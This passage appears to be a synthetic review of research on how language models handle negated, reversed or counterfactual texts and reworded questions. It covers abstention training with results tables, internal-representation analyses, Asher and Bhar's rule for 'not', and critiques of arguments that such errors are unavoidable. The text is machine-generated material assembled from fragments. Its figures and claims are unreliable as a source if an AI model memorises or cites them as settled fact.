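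Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google. When a question contains a negation, the parts of the model that retrieve the original answer become less active, while other parts promote a favored alternative of the same type, such as another city. The same changes occur when the model repeats its original answer, but they are too weak to change it. One component normally directs over a third of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". Negation cut this share to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only to 17.2% when it failed.

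However, some of these questions are odd. People rarely ask "What is never the capital of India?", so a model could reasonably treat the wording as a mistake. Models may therefore miss reversals in ordinary text less often than the high repetition rates suggest.

### Texts that contradict what a model has learned

A reversed text may also conflict with facts that a model learned in training. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the document places the games, the answer "Paris" gives the real location but is unfaithful to the text.

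The evidence on how models handle such conflicts is mixed. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in medical trial reports with invented words or toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently. This is what semantic faithfulness requires, though the researchers argue that the models follow the text too readily when it is dangerous.

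In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), by contrast, when a document made a conflicting claim, Claude Sonnet reported the document accurately only 66.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 10.3% when the prompt asked it to reason first, often because the model treated the document as a parody or thought experiment.

The scoring method can also change the result. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models wrote from true and false data. With one AI model as the judge, the texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With another judge, the gap was three to four times as large.

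### Rewording in newer models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. They used two automated checks to confirm that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and human annotators agreed for 92–98% of a sample. Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for some models, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results, such as a correct answer to one wording and an incorrect answer to another. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect these conflicts because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

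The newest models in this test were from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. Because the questions had no accompanying texts, the test measures how consistent models are in what they know or can calculate, rather than in how they read a passage.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not".

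Stronger models are more consistent, but not perfectly so. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

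This gap can be explained without sensitivity to wording. A model that makes random errors on 3% of questions would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Some variants also change the objects or layout, so they are not pure paraphrases. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so relatively few errors were on questions about text.

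## Which remedies have been proposed, and how well do they work?

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained models to abstain when the rationale is missing. This almost eliminated unsupported answers on texts edited in the same way as the training texts, but some models still gave many such answers when the edited texts read more naturally. The training did not help with reversed texts. Asher and Bhar later proposed a rule for handling "not", which improved results on single sentences, but they did not test it on the reversed texts. Asher also argues that language models cannot avoid such errors, but the argument depends on a doubtful interpretation of a model's probabilities.

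### Training models to abstain

In intervention-based training, researchers fine-tune a model on both intact texts and texts without the rationale. For CoQA, Chaturvedi and colleagues used three versions of each story. They trained the model to give the correct answer for the full story and for the story truncated after the rationale, and to answer "unknown" for the story with the rationale deleted. The truncated stories keep the model from learning to answer "unknown" whenever a story is short. For HotpotQA, they used only the intact and deleted versions. "Unknown" was therefore the target for about a third of the CoQA training examples and almost half of the HotpotQA examples.

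The table shows the results on CoQA, with the figures for original training in parentheses. The first two columns give exact match with the original answer, so lower scores are better. The last column gives the percentage of "unknown" replies to truncated stories, nearly all of which contain the answer.

| Model | Deleted | Deleted, natural sentence | "Unknown" on truncated stories |
|---|---|---|---|
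| BERT-base | 5.4 (48.2) | 36.3 (44.3) | 7.9 (2.2) |
| BERT-large | 5.1 (57.8) | 32.9 (46.3) | 7.3 (2.3) |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.3 (51.1) | 6.0 (28.2) | 5.2 (2.6) |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.0 (55.7) | 5.7 (32.0) | 4.0 (2.7) |
| XLNet-base | 6.4 (48.0) | 22.2 (45.3) | 10.9 (1.1) |
| XLNet-large | 5.5 (44.3) | 19.5 (42.4) | 10.7 (2.6) |

On the deleted stories, exact match fell to between 5.0% and 6.4%, and the models abstained in 93% to 95% of cases. On HotpotQA, exact match fell below 1%.

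The natural-sentence version is a harder test because it removes a cue. Most of the deleted stories in training ended with the answer as a bare word or phrase, so a model could learn to reply "unknown" whenever a story ended in a fragment. The two RoBERTa models still did well without this cue, but BERT-base kept giving the original answer in 36.3% of cases and XLNet-large in 19.5%.

BERT-base probably did even worse than its average suggests. About 1,920 of the 6,249 stories in this test are the same as in the bare-word test, because the researchers never had to restore the answer in them. If BERT-base abstained on those as often as it did in the bare-word test overall, it abstained on only about a quarter of the stories that ended with a new sentence. Chaturvedi and colleagues' conclusion that the trained models "do not solely rely on superficial cues" is therefore fair for RoBERTa but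 too favorable to BERT.

On HotpotQA, all six models passed the harder check, with exact match between 0.6% and 2.4%. But deleting text from HotpotQA passages can leave other signs of editing. One edited text begins "He assumed this position in September 1994", with nothing to show who "he" is. Models may have learned to abstain when a text has gaps like this or when its last sentence is off topic. Relying on those signs would not help them with a carefully edited text.

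The training also made models answer "unknown" somewhat too often. XLNet-large's share of "unknown" replies on truncated stories rose from 2.6% to 10.7%, although fewer than 1% of the questions are unanswerable. Its exact-match score on these stories fell from 78.5% to 74.1%. RoBERTa-large's score fell by only 0.6 points. BERT-base's score rose by 0.9 points even though it abstained more often, perhaps because the new method gave it about three times as many training examples.

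### What changed inside the models

Chaturvedi and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of different versions of a story. Each model represents its whole input as a summary vector, a list of numbers that helps it choose between replies such as "yes", "no" and "unknown". The researchers compared these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

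For RoBERTa-large with original training, deleting the rationale from the story barely changed the summary vector, with an average similarity of 0.88 between the two versions. After intervention-based training, the similarity was 0.47. Truncation alone had little effect under either method (0.97 and 0.95). For individual words that appear in both versions, the similarity between their vectors fell from 0.95 to 0.74 after intervention-based training. Chaturvedi and colleagues infer that the models' representations depend more on the rationale after this training.

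The evidence for this is limited. Whether a model replies "unknown" depends on the summary vector, so the vector has to change once the model learns to give that reply to stories with text deleted, even if it has only learned to detect a fragment at the end. BERT-base's similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.33, further than RoBERTa-large's, yet BERT-base did far worse with natural sentences. A better test would compare the vectors for intact stories with those for the natural-sentence version, or measure the effect of deleting an irrelevant sentence and adding a stray word.

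### Shortcuts in newer training data

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained newer models to abstain. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and receives a reward for each. If the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question, "I don't know" earned +1 and any answer earned −1. If it did, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

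In some runs, the sufficient and insufficient texts came from different kinds of question, one requiring several documents and the other a single passage. The table shows the error rates of Llama-3.1-8B after each type of training.

| Training data | Several documents: over-answering (%) | Several documents: over-abstention (%) | Single passage: over-answering (%) | Single passage: over-abstention (%) |
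|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient: several documents; insufficient: single passage | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient: single passage; insufficient: several documents | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.0 |
| Both versions of each text | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 7.7 |

When trained on mismatched data, the model learned to abstain based on the kind of question. It abstained on nearly every question that came with several documents, even when the documents contained the answer (third row). This effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B.

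Training on both versions of each text largely solved this problem, and the improvement carried over to a dataset the researchers had not used in training. There, Llama-3.1-8B's over-answering fell from 45.9% to 11.0%, while its over-abstention rose from 3.8% to 9.1%. Intervention-based training also pairs each edited text with its original, so it avoids this shortcut, but the edits can be recognisable.

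The proportion of sufficient to insufficient texts in the training data also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on insufficient texts, it abstained on 74.4% of the sufficient ones, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. After training only on sufficient texts, it answered 99.6% of the insufficient ones. Training on an equal mix reduced over-answering to 13.1% and over-abstention to 14.5%.

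More abstention data can still reduce one error while increasing the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the share of insufficient texts from half to three quarters cut over-answering from 19.8% to 11.3% but increased over-abstention from 18.3% to 33.8%.

These results might improve with cleaner data. Nobody checked the training texts by hand, so some "insufficient" ones probably still supported an answer. The training had little effect on most tests of general ability, though Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 34.9% to 31.0% after training on paired texts.

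### Why the training did not help with negation

Chaturvedi and colleagues report that intervention-based training made no significant difference to the negation results, but they give no scores. This is unsurprising, because the training teaches a model to abstain when the story doesn't support an answer, but a reversed story supports the opposite answer.

Teaching models to handle reversals would have required many more reversed stories than the 434 the team had made for its tests. People had to write those, whereas a program could delete the annotated sentences automatically, which produced 98,436 training examples for CoQA.

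Reversing the answer to a question took more than automatically inserting "not" into the text. In one news story, a man says that his wife tried to help a boy and spent "countless hours" consoling him. To reverse the answer to whether she consoled him, the researchers wrote that she "did not try to help" and changed "consoling" to "tormenting" so that the story wouldn't contradict itself. They worried that a model could learn from clumsy edits to change its answer whenever a text reads awkwardly.

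This obstacle is probably smaller now. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite passages to remove the support for an answer. A similar process could produce reversals, although people would still need to check the new labels.

### Treating "not" as an operation

Asher and Bhar proposed a method that needs no negated training examples. A language model normally processes "not" like any other word, by combining its representation with those of the surrounding words. Their method instead gives the model only the positive sentence. If the model assigns that sentence probability p, a separate rule assigns its negation 1 − p.

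To complete "The capital of France is not ...", the method starts with the model's probabilities for the positive sentence, "The capital of France is ...". In Asher and Bhar's example, these are 0.80 for Paris, 0.05 for Marseille and 0.15 for Toulouse. The rule subtracts each from 1, giving 0.20, 0.95 and 0.85, so the method chooses Marseille. Each new number is meant to be the probability of a separate statement, such as "The capital of France is not Marseille". The three can therefore add up to 2, which the probabilities of competing words could not.

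They tested this on fill-in-the-blank prompts. For instance, RoBERTa-large completed both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a ..." and its negation with "school". It gave the same answer to a prompt and its negation for 32 of 51 prompts before fine-tuning, 10 after fine-tuning on CoQA, and none with the new method.

The method makes this result almost inevitable. It takes the model's five most likely completions of the positive sentence and reverses their order, so the most likely one moves to last place regardless of the model's knowledge. The reversed ranking can also produce false statements. If a model's five completions of "A cat can ..." were "climb", "jump", "run", "hunt" and "swim", the method would produce "A cat cannot swim". Asher and Bhar checked whether the completions were meaningful, but not whether they were true. On a larger set of 2,926 prompts, 6 of RoBERTa-large's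 completions and 162 of BERT-large's were not meaningful.

The inference results are more informative. In this task, a model classifies a premise as entailing a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither ("neutral"). Negating the hypothesis swaps entailment and contradiction but leaves "neutral" unchanged. The method can therefore derive the label for a negated hypothesis from the model's label for the positive one.

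Negated premises are harder because "not" often applies to only part of a sentence. "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping" still implies that there was a man with blue shoes. Asher and Bhar split such premises into the part that "not" applies to and the rest, and wrote rules to combine the model's judgments about each part.

On a negated version of SNLI, a standard inference dataset, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 43% to 72%. When the researchers supplied the correct labels for the sentences without negation, the rules reached 96%, so most of the remaining errors came from Llama's judgments about those sentences.

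The gain partly reflects a weak starting point. With a negated premise, Llama alone was right only 11% or 12% of the time, whereas random guessing among three labels would give 33%. The researchers also divided the premises for the method but not for Llama alone. Asher and Bhar found that small changes to the prompt could greatly alter Llama's results, but fine-tuning it on positive examples led to a similar improvement, from 46% to 73%.

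They did not try the method on the reversed CoQA and HotpotQA stories. Their only question-answering test used sentences such as "there was no blue car", which the large BERT and RoBERTa models already answered perfectly after ordinary fine-tuning. The method would not directly apply to most of the reversed stories, because they replace one fact with another. For example, replacing "wool" with "timber" in the passage about Leeds adds no "not" for the rule to act on.

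Models can also learn to process negation without a special mechanism for "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines which words a model's internal components promote after a negated phrase. When "not" is applied to "gas", some components promote "solid", and when it is applied to "located near the ocean", they promote "inland". These components appear to represent the negated phrase as a whole.

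### Are such errors unavoidable?

Asher and Bhar argue that logical errors follow from the way language models assign probabilities to strings of words. A model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible strings, so a statement and its negation together receive less than 1, whereas a rational person's degrees of belief in the two add up to 1. For the same reason, the model cannot give every logical truth a probability of 1. In a chain of reasoning, the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so longer chains are less probable, and Asher and Bhar conclude that the model will eventually make an error. In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher and colleagues make a related argument about "every", which applies to collections of any size, while a model learns only from strings of limited length.

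The argument about strings equates the probability of producing a sentence with the degree of belief in it, but the two can differ. Someone who is certain that Paris is the capital of France is still unlikely to say so next, because they could say many other things. By this standard, even a perfectly logical speaker would be incoherent. A model's answer to a yes/no question is a better measure of what it accepts, since "yes" and "no" are the only serious options. Asher and Bhar note that the fine-tuned models treated their color questions as a choice between two exclusive answers, which "approximates the truth functional meaning of negation".

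A theorem can have many correct proofs, each of which a model is unlikely to write word for word, so a long chain of reasoning can have a low probability without containing a mistake. Its reliability depends on how often the model takes an invalid step. If this happened independently in 1% of steps, a chain of 100 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time. That is a serious problem for a model working alone, but an external check can catch the errors.

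Computer proof checking works for long proofs written by AI. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker rejects invalid steps, so the agents' logical mistakes could not remain in the finished proof. Questions about stories are harder to check this way because someone would first have to translate the story into a formal language, and the translation could misrepresent the text.

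The argument about "every" has a similar weakness. One version relies on longer strings having lower probability. The other assumes that, before training, a model assigns equal probability to every possible continuation of a pattern. A learner that started from this assumption would have no reason, after seeing a hundred blue objects, to expect the next to be blue, so the result would apply to people as well. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions about learning.

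They also tested older models, including RoBERTa-large, from 2019. They gave it short lists of objects and their colors, with one object that did not match, and asked questions such as "Is everything blue?" It answered correctly for the only list of two objects, two of the three lists of three objects, one of the four lists of four, and none of the 45 longer lists. This shows a clear failure in one model, but not that the failure is unavoidable.

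### Building in sentence structure

To remedy the errors with reworded questions, Chaturvedi and colleagues also suggested translating each question into a logical form and training the model to connect each object more closely with its own property. For example, in "The blue car was standing in front of a red house", the model's representation of "car" should depend strongly on "blue". Researchers could measure this by removing "blue" and checking how much the representation of "car" changes.

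Asher and colleagues did not test this idea in the paper, but they promised future work on a "full scale integration of semantic structure" into language models. Asher's 2026 work on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its input, does not build in semantic structure. *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2026) improves results on several language tasks by changing the function that turns attention scores into weights.
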